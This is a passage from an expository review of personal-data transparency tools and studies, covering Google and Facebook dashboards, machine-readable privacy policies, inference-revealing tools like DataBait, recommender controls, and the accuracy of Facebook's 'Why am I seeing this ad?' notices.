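The data also have to arrive in a form that software can read. *A Visualization Interface to Improve the Transparency of Collected Personal Data* (Schufrin, Reynolds and colleagues, 2020) describes a successor of sorts to Data Track that displays exports from Google, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter on one timeline. The researchers had to write a separate converter for each company. Of the exports they examined, only Twitter's came with documentation, and some data visible on a service's website were missing from its export.

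This had not improved much by 2026. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2026), which compares Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, notes that exports differ even between similar platforms because the GDPR sets no standard for their structure or content. In Borem (2024), people who read their own exports found them overwhelming and confusing. They wanted companies to justify holding the data and to let them delete individual items.

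### Privacy policies that software can read

Data Track also needed each company's policy in a structured form. *TILT* (Grünewald and Pallas, 2020) presents such a format. In a TILT file, a company enters the information that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require into fixed fields, with a separate set for each kind of data it collects. Each file has a version number and a date, so a program like Data Track could record which terms a customer had accepted.

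Earlier formats could not express all of this. P3P, a web standard from around 2000, offered only a short list of purposes, and the advertising industry's consent framework left out automated decisions. TILT includes them, and if a company states that it makes automated decisions, checking software rejects the file unless it also describes the logic and the intended effects.

The software checks only the form of an entry. TILT's own example of a legal basis, "GDPR-99-1-a", fits the required pattern, but Article 99 of the GDPR only sets the date the regulation took effect, so no company could rely on it. Similarly, "we use an algorithm" would pass as a description of the logic behind an automated decision.

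Grünewald and Pallas also built a browser extension that summarises a TILT file, and a tool that maps the links between companies using the recipients they name. If Marta's shop, the advertising company and the broker all published such files, a consumer group could trace the route from the shop to the lender without reading each policy. But a company may list a category of recipient, such as "advertising partners", instead of names, and the trail would end there. TILT also leaves out the personal data themselves, which Grünewald and Pallas considered too varied for a common format, so it would not have shown Marta's score.

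They hope the law will help TILT spread. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to take appropriate technical measures to protect data, taking cost into account, so a cheap, ready-made tool could in time become hard for companies to refuse. In *Enabling Versatile Privacy Interfaces Using Machine-Readable Transparency Information*, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) later connected such files to a privacy dashboard and to a chatbot that also works as a voice assistant. In their user study, both informed people effectively and quickly.

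Recent work also tries to extract this information without the companies' help. In 2020, Grünewald and Pallas judged that software could not extract it from ordinary privacy policies accurately enough to support anything with legal weight. *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* (2025) uses large language models to mark the words in a policy that address each of the GDPR's requirements. A tool like Data Track could store the results for companies that never adopt TILT, although the record would be no more specific than the policy.

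## Company dashboards: Google My Activity and Facebook's off-site activity page

Data Track needed cooperation from the companies whose records it displayed, but hardly any cooperated. Two of the largest companies built their own pages. Google launched My Activity in June 2016, and in August 2019 Facebook launched Off-Facebook Activity, which shows data that other companies send to Facebook.

### What each page shows and what it leaves out

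My Activity lists what a person has done on Google's services, including searches, YouTube videos, Maps and activity from Chrome and Android phones. Each entry gives the action, such as "Searched for USENIX 2021", with the time and the device. People can filter the list by date or service, delete entries, and tell Google to stop saving a kind of activity. Stopping does not delete what Google has already saved, and Google warns that it will end personalisation. In 2019 Google added automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, but people with older accounts have to turn it on.

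Some of a person's Google data is kept outside My Activity. Ad settings are on another page, and Timeline, a personal map of where someone has been, is stored on her phone. If she deletes a place from Timeline, Google may still have a rough record of where she was, because her search history can include her location. Google also warns in *Delete your activity* that it sometimes saves activity in places other than My Activity.

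The Facebook page covered what people did on other companies' sites and apps. *Now You Can See and Control the Data That Apps and Websites* (Egan and Baser, 2019), Facebook's announcement of the page, gives the example of a clothing website. The site sends Facebook a report that somebody on a particular device looked at a pair of shoes. Facebook matches the device to an account and shows the account's owner ads for those shoes. Shops could also report purchases made in person. The page listed the companies that had sent reports, with the number of interactions for each. Consumer Reports found that the list went back six months.

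If Marta's shop had been reporting to Facebook, the page would have shown her its name. She would have learned little from clicking the name, because every company's entry gave the same generic examples, such as a search or a purchase. To see that Facebook knew about her visits at three in the morning, she would have had to download a file and read lists of time-stamped events.

The controls on Facebook's off-site activity page were weaker than they looked. The button for clearing past activity showed a picture of a bin, but it only unlinked the data from the user's account and did not delete it. Another setting did the same for future data, and Consumer Reports pointed out that it also disabled Facebook Login, which many people use to sign in to other services. Companies kept sending data to Facebook whichever control people used.

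Both pages leave out inferred data. Marta would find a list of the times she browsed at night, but not what the company concluded from them or how those conclusions affected what she saw.

### What 153 people thought of their Google records

Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021), in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, studied whether My Activity makes people more or less worried about Google. They recruited 153 Americans who had used a Google account for more than three years. A browser extension kept each participant on their own My Activity page for two minutes, during which the average participant scrolled past about a hundred entries. It then showed them up to nine of their own records from Search, YouTube and Maps, some a few days old and others three or eighteen months old. The extension handled the records on the participant's computer, so the researchers never saw them.

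Participants rated their concern about Google's data collection, and how often they benefited from it, before visiting My Activity and again near the end of the survey. Concern fell for 40% of them, stayed the same for 45% and rose for 15%. Perceived benefit rose for 29% and fell for 10%. Only 37% said they would change a setting, and 26% planned to use Google's products differently.

One explanation is that what people learned from the page reassured them, and some of the results support this. A third of the participants said the page surprised them, 35% said Google held more than they had expected, and 76% agreed that the page helped them understand what Google collects. After seeing it, more of them named better suggestions as a benefit (70 people, up from 46), and more mentioned being able to look up their own history. They may have realised what they were getting in return for their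 data.

The other explanation is that the page reassured people without telling them much about the things they feared. Participants rated their concern lower after the visit, but the reasons they gave in their own words barely changed. The number who described privacy worries went from 79 to 72, and the number who worried about the sheer amount of data rose from 15 to 21. Their reasons were mostly about misuse, leaks and sharing, which the page has no information about. One participant complained that it showed "what I have done but not how they are using it". Even after the visit, 39% thought Google collected the data to sell it.

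The survey itself may also have reassured people. Before the final ratings, the researchers asked participants whether the data collection improved their experience of Google and showed them Google's reasons for it. About two thirds found those reasons at least slightly appropriate. The study had no control group that answered the same questions without visiting the page, so reading Google's reasons could explain some of the drop in concern. Farke and colleagues acknowledge that only a randomised trial could rule out other causes.

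Both explanations are probably partly right. People learned about what Google collects but almost nothing about what it does with the data, so what they saw gave them no basis for feeling reassured about how the data is used. This fits an earlier study by Herder and van Maaren, which Farke and colleagues cite, in which removing derived and inferred data had a positive effect on people's trust and perceived risk. A company that wants its users to feel comfortable therefore has a reason to show them only the raw records. Farke and colleagues suggest showing the records with the inferences drawn from them, so that a search for the Seattle Seahawks would appear next to the interest in American football that Google derives from it.

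### Why Facebook's page had the opposite effect

Arias-Cabarcos, Khalili and Strufe (2022), in *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'*, ran a similar study of the Off-Facebook Activity page in April 2021. They paid 100 Facebook users in the UK to look at their own activity page, and advertised the study as about social networks, without mentioning privacy. More than a year after the page opened worldwide, 85 of the 100 had never heard of it.

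Afterwards, participants were significantly less comfortable with Facebook's data collection. Two thirds had found something surprising, most often how much data Facebook received and from how many companies. Of the 77 whose screenshots showed the number of companies, 40% had guessed too low. Some were also upset to see companies they did not recognise, and others to see companies they had trusted. One participant, whose banking app had been sending data to Facebook, wrote, "If I can trust anyone, it should be my bank." About 58% of the words participants chose to describe their feelings were negative and 20% were positive.

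| | Google My Activity | Off-Facebook Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 in the US | 100 in the UK |
| Time on the page | 2 minutes, then up to 9 records | About 9 minutes |
| Who recorded the activity | Google | Other companies |
| Had used the page before | 36% | 13% |
| Change in attitude | Less concerned, saw more benefit | Less comfortable |
| Stated plans | 37% would change a setting | 81% more likely to restrict companies that share data |

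Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues think the type of information explains the contrast, which seems the most likely reason. People know that they typed a search into Google, and 92% of Farke's participants remembered their recent searches. They are unlikely to remember agreeing that their bank could report to Facebook. My Activity also helps people find things like a video they watched last week, while a list of companies that report on them has no such use.

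But the studies also differ in that one asked about concern and the other about comfort, and only the Google study showed people the company's reasons before the final question. Almost half of the Facebook participants had a background in IT, and most were under 35. The clearest test would be to show people which other websites report their visits to Google. My Activity did not offer such a list in 2019, when Urban, Degeling and colleagues found in *Your Hashed IP Address* that Google disclosed visits only to sites it controlled, such as YouTube, although it tracks people across many others. People in the Google study may therefore have been calm partly because of what Google chose to list.

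The Facebook participants also came to see the company as slightly more honest, apparently because it had shown them unwelcome facts, but they trusted it less to use their data predictably.

### Meta withdraws the disconnect setting

In 2019, Egan and Baser of Facebook expected the off-site activity page to have "some impact on our business" but considered people's control over their data more important. In June 2026, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, announced that it would remove the setting that disconnects outside data from an account. Meta's stated reason, in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), was that two settings covered "similar ground".

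According to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026), the old setting determined whether the data stayed linked to a person's account, while the remaining one, "Activity from other businesses", determines only whether Meta uses the data to personalise what they see. Businesses may send Meta this activity "regardless of your choice", and Meta may use it to improve its products, according to a Meta support note quoted in tbreak's *Meta Replaces Off-Facebook Activity With Weaker Control*.

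Purchases and games played on other companies' sites used to influence only the ads Meta showed people. In July 2026, Meta began using this data in the United States and some other countries to personalize the Facebook feed and its AI assistant's answers too. The places it left out at launch include Europe, the UK, Brazil, South Korea and Kenya, according to Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses*. All five have general data protection laws, which the United States lacks at federal level, so the law is a likely reason, though Meta has not said so.

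Users can still look up which advertisers have included them in an audience and refuse ads on that basis, according to Meta's *Settings you can manage across your accounts in an Accounts Center*. A blogger at Pixel Envy found hundreds of businesses listed, many of which he had never heard of. Most had "uploaded or used a list" containing his email address or phone number.

### What 22 advertising companies disclosed

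Google and Facebook are the best-known companies with such pages, but far from the only ones. Urban and colleagues checked the members of three advertising industry associations and found 22 companies that gave people fairly easy access to their data, on a web page or in reply to a request. The researchers then asked for their own data.

Thirteen of the companies showed the interest categories they had inferred, which the Google and Facebook pages leave out. Another six did not show such categories, although they said in their privacy policies that they inferred them. Six listed the websites where they had tracked the person. Only three of the 22 met the expectations that earlier studies had found among users. Some of the data made no sense. The study takes its title from a profile that read "Your hashed IP address: Ubuntu", although a hashed IP address is a scrambled network address and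 Ubuntu is an operating system.

The researchers then showed 490 Americans nine real profiles, each made up of interest categories, a list of tracked websites, or technical logs. About 76% said they understood the interest categories and found them helpful for seeing what companies do with personal data. For lists of tracked websites, 53% said they understood them and 47% found them helpful. Only 39% found technical logs helpful. But when participants chose which kind they would want to receive themselves, almost as many put tracked websites first (41%) as interest categories (45%). Urban and colleagues suggest that people see a list of visits as fact and a list of interests as the company's guess.

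These figures are based on what people said they understood, and the data in question belonged to strangers. When participants in the same survey had to pick the true statements about online advertising from a list of seven, they chose the false ones about as often as the true ones. This is also a reason for caution about the 76% of Farke's participants who said My Activity helped them understand Google.

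Many people would not ask companies for their data. When an ad did not name the company that had placed it, 24% of participants knew whom to contact about their data, compared with 46% when it did. Only 19 of the 490 participants had ever requested their data from any company, and 65% thought that companies would not hand over everything if asked.

All the companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed claimed to provide all of a person's data, and one interviewee thought a missing list of interests would be grounds for a complaint. But another was certain that many companies do not know how much data they have. One company had prepared for at least ten thousand requests a month and received fewer than ten in a year.

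### Profiles that people can edit

Newer pages show people some of what a system has inferred about them and let them change it. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in the United States. It lists the topics Instagram has inferred that a person wants to see in Reels, its feed of short videos, and lets her add topics or ask for less of them. For example, if a few late-night videos led Instagram to list dieting among a user's interests, she could see that and ask for less of it.

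AI chat assistants have similar pages. OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps a list of "saved memories", such as the fact that a user is vegetarian, and the user can delete them one by one. In April 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, but the list did not show what it took from them. To make ChatGPT forget a fact, a user had to delete both the saved memory and the conversation in which she had mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude gained a memory feature later that year. It writes a summary of what it has learned about the user, who can read and edit it.

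A readable list of topics does not prove that the system uses it. Instagram could rank videos using thousands of signals and produce the topics as a summary, in which case deleting a topic might change only some of what the user sees. The same problem affects data from other businesses. eWeek notes that Meta's private chat modes do nothing about the purchases those businesses have reported, which can now also influence the assistant's answers.

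In 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested how well such controls work on YouTube. Almost 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups that determined which of YouTube's own signals the button sent. In the control group, it sent none. Mozilla then compared more than 500 million later recommendations to see how often YouTube still offered videos similar to the rejected ones.

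| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the strongest signal prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. YouTube objected that its buttons are not meant to block whole topics or viewpoints, since this could trap viewers in an echo chamber. That is a fair point about "Not interested", which a viewer might press because of one bad video, but it would be a poor defence of a page like "Your Algorithm", where people name the topic themselves. Researchers could use the same method to test such a page, giving some users a button that removes a topic and others a button that does nothing, then counting how many recommendations on that topic each group sees.

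A user can roughly test whether a chat assistant still uses a deleted memory by opening a new conversation and asking something the deleted fact would affect. For example, a vegetarian could delete the memory of her diet and then ask for a recipe. Asking the assistant what it remembers is less reliable, because it may leave out things that still affect its answers.

### Article 27 of the Digital Services Act

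Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act sets rules for recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what people see on a platform. Since February 2024 it has applied to all online platforms except those run by small companies. Covered platforms must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options people have for changing those parameters. Where a platform offers several options, people must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

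Users can enforce these rules in court. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta, whose apps kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. The court ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands keep their choice.

The duty to explain, however, concerns the system in general. A platform can meet it with one text for everyone, such as "we consider which videos you watch to the end", without telling users which interests it has assigned to them. Article 27 does not require a page like "Your Algorithm" or set a standard for how much an edit must change. It probably does not cover a chat assistant's memory either, because it applies to services that distribute users' content to the public. Europeans who want to know what a platform or assistant has concluded about them can still make a request under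 Article 15 of the GDPR.

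## Tools that show what can be inferred: DataBait and Algorithmic Mirror

The Google and Facebook pages leave out what the companies infer, and a user who makes a request under Article 15 learns only what the company tells her. Researchers have also tried drawing the inferences themselves, using the data a company holds about someone or similar data. This shows the user what her data could reveal, whether or not any company has made those inferences.

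### How DataBait works

DataBait came out of USEMP, an EU-funded research project coordinated from Paris. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, USEMP aimed to reduce the imbalance between what social networks can do with data and what citizens can do to control it.

When a user registers with DataBait and links her Facebook account, the platform collects her photos, status updates and comments and sorts them into categories with its own classifiers. *Facebook Users Attitudes towards Secondary Use of Personal Information* (Padyab, Päivärinta and colleagues, 2016) describes two of these tools. "Image Leaks" searches the photos for more than 17,000 visual concepts and shows those it finds in a word cloud, with the most frequent in the largest type. Clicking a word shows the photos behind it and the program's confidence score for each. "Location Leaks"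 guesses cities from the text of her posts and uses different colours for places she gave to Facebook and places the program inferred.

The platform also gives disclosure scores, which indicate how much a person's shared data reveal about each sensitive dimension. According to Padyab in *Social Media Data Mining and User Empowerment*, it covers 96 attributes in nine categories, with examples from health, hobbies and psychology. Padyab's example of an indirect disclosure is a person who holds a martini or a cigarette in 98% of her photos, from which someone could predict liver failure or lung cancer. No single photo would support that prediction, and people rarely look at all their photos together.

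### Profile transparency

The legal idea behind DataBait is "profile transparency", which follows from Hildebrandt's argument that people need to see the profiles applied to them as well as their own data. Hildebrandt worked on USEMP, and *Increasing transparency and privacy for online social network users* (Popescu, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2016) ties the idea to the duty to explain automated decisions in the GDPR, then still a draft. DataBait's scores were meant to show people which kinds of profile they match, and so how advertisers, insurers or employers might treat them.

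Popescu and colleagues thought a tool run by the social networks would have the widest effect, but they doubted the networks would offer one. A network may regard its inferences as trade secrets, and users may not believe what the network tells them, so the project built DataBait as an independent platform. They hoped, as the makers of TILT later did, that what became Article 25 of the GDPR would oblige companies to adopt good transparency tools. But DataBait does not fulfil Facebook's duty to inform people, because Facebook has no part in what it shows.

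Users of DataBait sign a Data Licensing Agreement instead of just ticking a consent box. They license their data for calculating the scores, and the project must give them the visualisations in return. Popescu and colleagues preferred a contract because people can withdraw consent at any time and rarely know what they are consenting to. The agreement still has to include explicit consent for sensitive data because the platform creates such data. If a user checks whether her photos suggest an illness, a second organisation then holds that information.

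### What is possible and what a company did

DataBait's main weakness is that it shows what its own models infer, and Facebook's models may infer something else. Padyab and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think their results are close because Facebook's privacy policy allows the company to run similar analyses. That is a weak argument, since the policy doesn't show that Facebook runs them.

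Padyab's slides offer a better reply, that if this project can infer something, others can too. They cite published results in support, including a study that predicted gender from Facebook status updates with 92% accuracy and another that predicted sexual orientation from friendships with 78% accuracy. On this view, DataBait demonstrates what anyone with the same data could find out.

If DataBait infers something from a person's photos, a company with the same photos probably could too, but a company with more data or better models might also infer things that DataBait misses. Some people who tried DataBait took an unremarkable result as reassurance that their photos did not give the wrong impression, though the result could not establish this.

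A tool like this is also limited to the categories its makers have data for. Marta's lender found its pattern in the payment records of several hundred thousand customers, which no outside research project has. DataBait might have inferred that Marta was often awake at three in the morning, but not that the lender would count this against her. Finding that out requires experiments on the company's own system.

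### Seeing someone else's results and seeing one's own

Padyab and colleagues held six focus groups in 2015. In the first three, 12 people saw only screenshots of DataBait. In the other three, 15 people ran it on their own Facebook accounts. Some people took part in both rounds.

Those who saw the screenshots found them frightening, but doubted that the tool would find anything unusual about themselves and said they could judge their own posts without it. People who saw their own results talked more concretely about who might use the information and for what, and several said they would delete photos. One woman had avoided Facebook's phone app for fear it would reveal her location, then discovered that her posts hinted at it anyway.

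Another participant lived in northern Sweden, and DataBait found a lot of snow in her photos. She realised that a company might class her as a lover of winter, although she prefers summer. As with Marta's file, the wrong conclusion would come from accurate data.

The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the groups were small and the researchers did not assign people to the two rounds at random. They also recorded what people said in front of others and did not check whether anyone deleted a photo.

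### Trackers alone or the interests they could infer

Weinshel, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Oh, the Places You've Been!*, ran a larger and better controlled test. Their browser extension, Tracking Transparency, records the trackers on each page a person visits and estimates which interests the tracking companies could infer. For example, a company with trackers on a page about dogs and a page about football could infer that the visitor likes pets and sports.

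The extension does this on the user's computer, so she doesn't have to send her browsing history to anyone. It compares the words on a page with lists of 1,000 keywords for each of Google's advertising topics. Each match adds 1/*i* to the topic's score, where *i* is the keyword's rank on the list. For example, a page containing a topic's first and fourth keywords would score 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 for that topic. The page is assigned the topic with the highest score. In a test of the method, 61% of ratings agreed that the topic was accurate. Weinshel and colleagues point out that advertisers' profiles are often wrong too, but the advertisers' mistakes may be different from the extension's.

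The 425 participants, all in the United States, used one of six randomly assigned versions for a week. The median participant encountered 148 different trackers in that time. Before the study, participants had typically estimated between 10 and 20.

| What the version showed | People | Surprised by the number of trackers | Surprised that companies infer interests | Median estimate of trackers after use |
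|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text about targeted ads | 71 | 4% | 13% | 20 |
| Own browsing history only | 82 | 9% | 1% | 50 |
| Trackers on the current page | 63 | 49% | 2% | 30 |
| Map of sites and their trackers | 70 | 39% | 4% | 50 |
| Trackers over the whole week | 66 | 42% | 2% | 80 |
| The same, plus possible interests | 73 | 42% | 22% | 100 |

People who saw the possible interests were significantly more likely than those who read the general text to say they would use private browsing, block trackers, turn on the browser's Do Not Track setting and look for more information. A list of the trackers on the current page also raised all four intentions compared with the text. The version with interests did not do significantly better on any of the four than that list or the version that showed a week of trackers without interests. Showing people what companies could infer about them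 taught some of them that inference happens, but there is no good evidence that it made them more determined to act than seeing the trackers alone did.

The study did not measure actions. Most participants in every version said they had become more likely to protect themselves, though Weinshel and colleagues think this may partly reflect a wish to give the expected answer. One of the four intentions was to use the Do Not Track setting, which does very little. Participants' broader views of tracking hardly changed. They mostly used the extension while answering the final survey, and their most common question was how to block trackers or get more control.

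The extension's activity page shows browsing and tracking for each hour of the week, so it could have shown Marta that trackers were recording her visits at three in the morning. But the extension works only in desktop browsers, and she shops on her phone.

### Algorithmic Mirror

Teenagers use several platforms, and each keeps its own record of them. Algorithmic Mirror, a tool from researchers at Oxford, the MIT Media Lab and Carnegie Mellon University, turns people's YouTube, TikTok and Netflix histories into maps of their interests that they can explore and follow over time. *Supporting adolescents to challenge algorithmic profiling in online platforms* (Kondo and Rocher, 2025) reports on a study of the tool with 27 participants aged 12 to 16. By exploring their own data, participants learned how much the platforms collected, how long they kept it, and that profiling could span several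 platforms. They also questioned the categories the tool had put them in. Their wish for more control had a lot to do with identity, meaning how the platforms portrayed them.

An earlier version of the tool combined YouTube and Spotify data. In *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), one of the 14 participants compared the two maps and said that "different personalities exist within each platform". Nine of the 14 thought the tool's categories and summaries described their interests accurately.

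That result gives little evidence of what YouTube has inferred, for the same reason as with DataBait. It may not even be good evidence of the tool's accuracy, since Weinshel and colleagues cite research in which people were reluctant to correct profiles that software had made of them. The combined map also draws on more data than any one platform normally holds. Netflix does not normally have a teenager's TikTok history, so the map shows what a company could see if it obtained both, as Marta's data broker did with her shopping and loyalty card records.

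Kondo and Rocher conclude that platforms and policymakers need to make structural reforms to give children more transparency and influence. The study did not test whether the tool changed what the teenagers watched or which settings they used.

### Five minutes on an invented social network

Large language models have made this kind of demonstration much easier to build, because one model can guess many attributes without separate training for each. Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026), in *The Neighborhood*, used one to show people how a model profiles them. They built a small social network where another language model wrote the posts and replies of invented users. The 262 participants thought they were trying out a new platform. They made a profile, then spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking and following. The researchers explained only afterwards that an AI model could infer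 personal traits from this activity, and offered to show them. They gave reports to 218 people, and the other 44 declined.

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got people's gender right 78% of the time and their age group 43% of the time. The age result is poor. The researchers' earlier tests used five age groups, one of them 27 to 45, and 58% of the participants were between 25 and 44. If the reports used the same groups, always answering "27 to 45" would probably have been more accurate. Some participants had typed their location into their profile, so the model did not always have to infer it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

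Participants' reactions ranged from "impressed" to "freaked out", and several were pleased that the model had underestimated their age. Most had described themselves as protective of their data. Afterwards, 57% expected to think more carefully about what they did online. Yu and colleagues did not contact them again, and say that only a follow-up could show whether anyone's behaviour changed.

Participants in this exercise don't have to hand over years of real posts, as they do with DataBait. But they also learn less about themselves, because five minutes on an unfamiliar site provides little information for a profile. The exercise works best as a lesson about what the technology can do.

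### What lasted after eight months

One small study, *Critical big data literacy tools* (Sander, 2020), did follow up with its participants. Sander gave ten students in Cardiff 40 minutes with three teaching resources: the interactive web series *Do Not Track*, the website *Me and My Shadow* and a short video. These resources explain data collection in general and how to limit it, but unlike DataBait, they do not profile the user's own posts. Sander questioned the students before the session and a week later, and interviewed five of them after eight months.

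After a week, eight of the ten were more concerned about privacy, five of them substantially so. Half had checked their privacy settings, many had installed blockers, and one had started using the Tor browser.

After eight months, two of the five interviewees had become more concerned and had taken extensive steps to limit what they disclosed, which they attributed to the tools. Neither had taken a special interest in privacy before. Two others were concerned about some aspects. The fifth had reacted most dramatically at first ("everyone knows everything about me, I need to delete myself") but had returned to old habits after a few small changes. The five had volunteered for the interviews, so they may have been more interested than the other participants, and there was no comparison group. Still, the fifth participant's strong first reaction did not predict later behaviour, which is a reason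 for caution about studies that measure only first reactions.

Sander also found that resignation, the feeling that it is too late or too hard to protect one's data, did not mean that the students were indifferent. Some had given up on protecting certain data and concentrated on the rest. Even those who seemed unconcerned felt guilty about it, and one said "I know I'm wrong". Many worried about privacy but could not picture any specific harm from disclosing their data. Hargittai and Marwick (2016), in *What Can I Really Do?*, used focus groups to explain why young adults who say they care about privacy still share so much, and likewise described apathy as a response to having little control.

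Practical obstacles mattered too. One student found it easy to switch search engines because that affected nobody else, but did not want to persuade everyone they knew to switch messaging apps. Students asked for easier ways to opt out, much as Weinshel's participants had asked how to block trackers. A tool that shows more inferences but offers no way to stop them might make people more resigned, though none of these studies tested this.

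DataBait's designers also planned to give users control, and *User Empowerment for Enhanced Online Presence Management* (2015) describes functions that automatically change a person's privacy settings in response to what the platform finds. But privacy settings on a social network mainly determine what other users can see. One focus group participant had already deleted a lot from Facebook and was afraid that the company still had it.

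## "Why am I seeing this ad?": explanations on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must tell each person why they are seeing each ad, which goes further than the general explanation required by Article 27. Facebook had offered such notices since 2014, behind a button beside the ad, and Google and Twitter (now X) later added their own. Researchers can check these notices more easily than a dashboard, because anyone can buy an ad, and a researcher who chose the audience knows what the notice should contain.

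### Three processes behind one ad

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) divides the path from a person's data to an ad into three processes. In data inference, the platform infers attributes such as "Motherhood" or "New mover" from the person's data. In audience selection, an advertiser picks the attributes it wants, sets a price and chooses a goal, such as reaching as many people as possible. In matching, the platform runs an auction among all the advertisers who want to reach that person at that moment to decide whose ad to show.

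| Process | Who decides | What Facebook explained in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Data inference | Facebook | Part of it, on the Ad Preferences page |
| Audience selection | The advertiser | Part of it, in the notice beside the ad |
| Matching and auction | Facebook | Nothing |

The notice beside the ad therefore covered only the advertiser's choice of audience. Even a perfect notice could show a user only that she belonged to that audience. She might have belonged to hundreds of others that day, and the notice did not explain why she saw this advertiser's ad instead of another's. Andreou and colleagues also left matching out of their study, because the result depends on every competing advertiser and on who else is online.

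Across ten countries, the researchers collected 1,420 ready-made attributes that advertisers could choose from. In the United States, 45% of the attributes came from data brokers and similar partners, and included net worth, types of credit card and recent house moves. Advertisers could also upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers, and Facebook would find the matching accounts.

### Buying ads to test the notices

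Andreou and colleagues wrote a browser extension that saved every ad a volunteer saw on Facebook, along with its notice. They recruited 35 colleagues and relatives and collected 26,173 ads. This collection showed what the notices looked like but not whether they were accurate, since only the advertiser knows what targeting it asked for.

The researchers ran 135 ad campaigns of their own, promoting holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, and aimed them at their volunteers using attributes that Facebook had already assigned to those volunteers. Campaigns often failed when the audience had fewer than 20 people, so the researchers padded it, for example by mixing the volunteers into a list of 10,000 public French phone numbers. They also bid €25 per thousand views, when Facebook typically suggested €7 to €8. Of the campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and 14 volunteers supplied 254 notices.

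Fourteen people are enough to show that notices can be incomplete, because a single notice that omits a criterion the researchers had set proves it. The sample is weaker support for the general rules that the researchers inferred from the pattern of omissions, which they present as likely rather than proven.

### One reason out of several

A typical notice had two parts. The first stated a reason as fact, for example that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The second began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and gave an age range, a gender and a place.

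In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people with two or three attributes at once, and every volunteer who saw the ad had all of them. The first part of the notice never listed more than one. The order in which the researchers entered the attributes did not affect which one appeared, but two other factors did.

If the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, the notice gave the more common one. This held for all 52 notices from the 23 campaigns that tested it. For example, an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) produced a notice about video games. If the types differed, demographic attributes took precedence, followed by interests, membership of an uploaded customer list, and behaviours. Both rules favoured the less revealing reason. Andreou and colleagues point out that a rare attribute would usually tell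 a user more than a common one, and that earlier research found people often consider behaviours more sensitive than demographics.

Some criteria never appeared in the notices. When the researchers excluded people with a certain attribute, the notice omitted this. When they used an attribute from the data broker Acxiom, the notice named Acxiom but not the attribute. If an advertiser had used a broker's data to find people who had just moved house, Marta could have learned which broker supplied the data, but not that her move was the reason she saw the ad.

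Notices could also include criteria that the advertiser had not chosen. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet every notice suggested that the advertiser might want people living in or near a particular place, which was wherever the volunteer was. Andreou and colleagues did not think Facebook meant to mislead anyone, and the wording was hedged, but a reader in Nice would naturally have concluded that the advertiser wanted people there.

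The Ad Preferences page, which showed what Facebook had inferred about users, was also vague. It listed between 4 and 893 attributes per volunteer, and about 4% of them changed from one day to the next, but the page showed no history of the changes. It gave reasons for interests, but 97% of these reasons were imprecise. Most cited a page the volunteer had liked or an ad they had clicked on, without identifying it. The page omitted attributes from data brokers, which Facebook said was deliberate because it had not collected them itself.

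### Hiding a criterion behind a common one

An advertiser who knew these rules could have exploited them. Suppose a lender wants to offer expensive loans to people who are trying to give up gambling. Facebook lists two million people as interested in gambling recovery groups and 915 million as interested in video games. The lender targets people with both interests, and 1.2 million people match. (All these figures are invented except the 915 million.)

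Both attributes are interests, so the notice shows only the more common one. All 1.2 million people read that the lender wants to reach people interested in video games. That is true, but only about one in 760 people with that interest qualified for the ad. The interest left out of the notice excluded nearly 914 million other video game fans, while the video game interest only cut the lender's audience from 2 million to 1.2 million.

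The disguise shrinks the lender's audience by two fifths, but the lender could lose fewer people by picking an attribute that nearly everybody has. Andreou and colleagues suggest "Facebook access (mobile): all mobile devices", which covered two billion people. By their ranking of attribute types, however, this would hide only another behaviour, because an interest takes precedence over a behaviour. To hide an interest, the lender could use a broad demographic group, such as millennials if it preferred younger borrowers anyway. The study showed how such a disguise could work, but did not look for advertisers who used one.

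### When the platform picks the audience

All of this assumes that the advertiser chooses the audience, but since 2022 Meta has offered advertisers a tool called Advantage+ Audiences that does much of the choosing. Advertisers don't have to supply any interests. Meta uses models to look for likely customers based on past purchases and sign-ups, browsing, and the ad clicks of people who seem similar.

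Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, trace the change to several pressures. Apple's restrictions on tracking across apps left Meta with less data from advertisers. Meta had also settled American civil rights cases over job and housing ads, and between 2022 and 2024 it removed thousands of attributes from its targeting options. As a result, more decisions are made when ads are matched to people, a step the notices have never explained, and fewer when advertisers select an audience, which the notices do explain. An advertiser may now specify only "adults in the United States" and leave the rest to a model. A notice that reports this describes the advertiser's choice completely and accurately, but it gives readers almost no help in understanding why they saw the ad.

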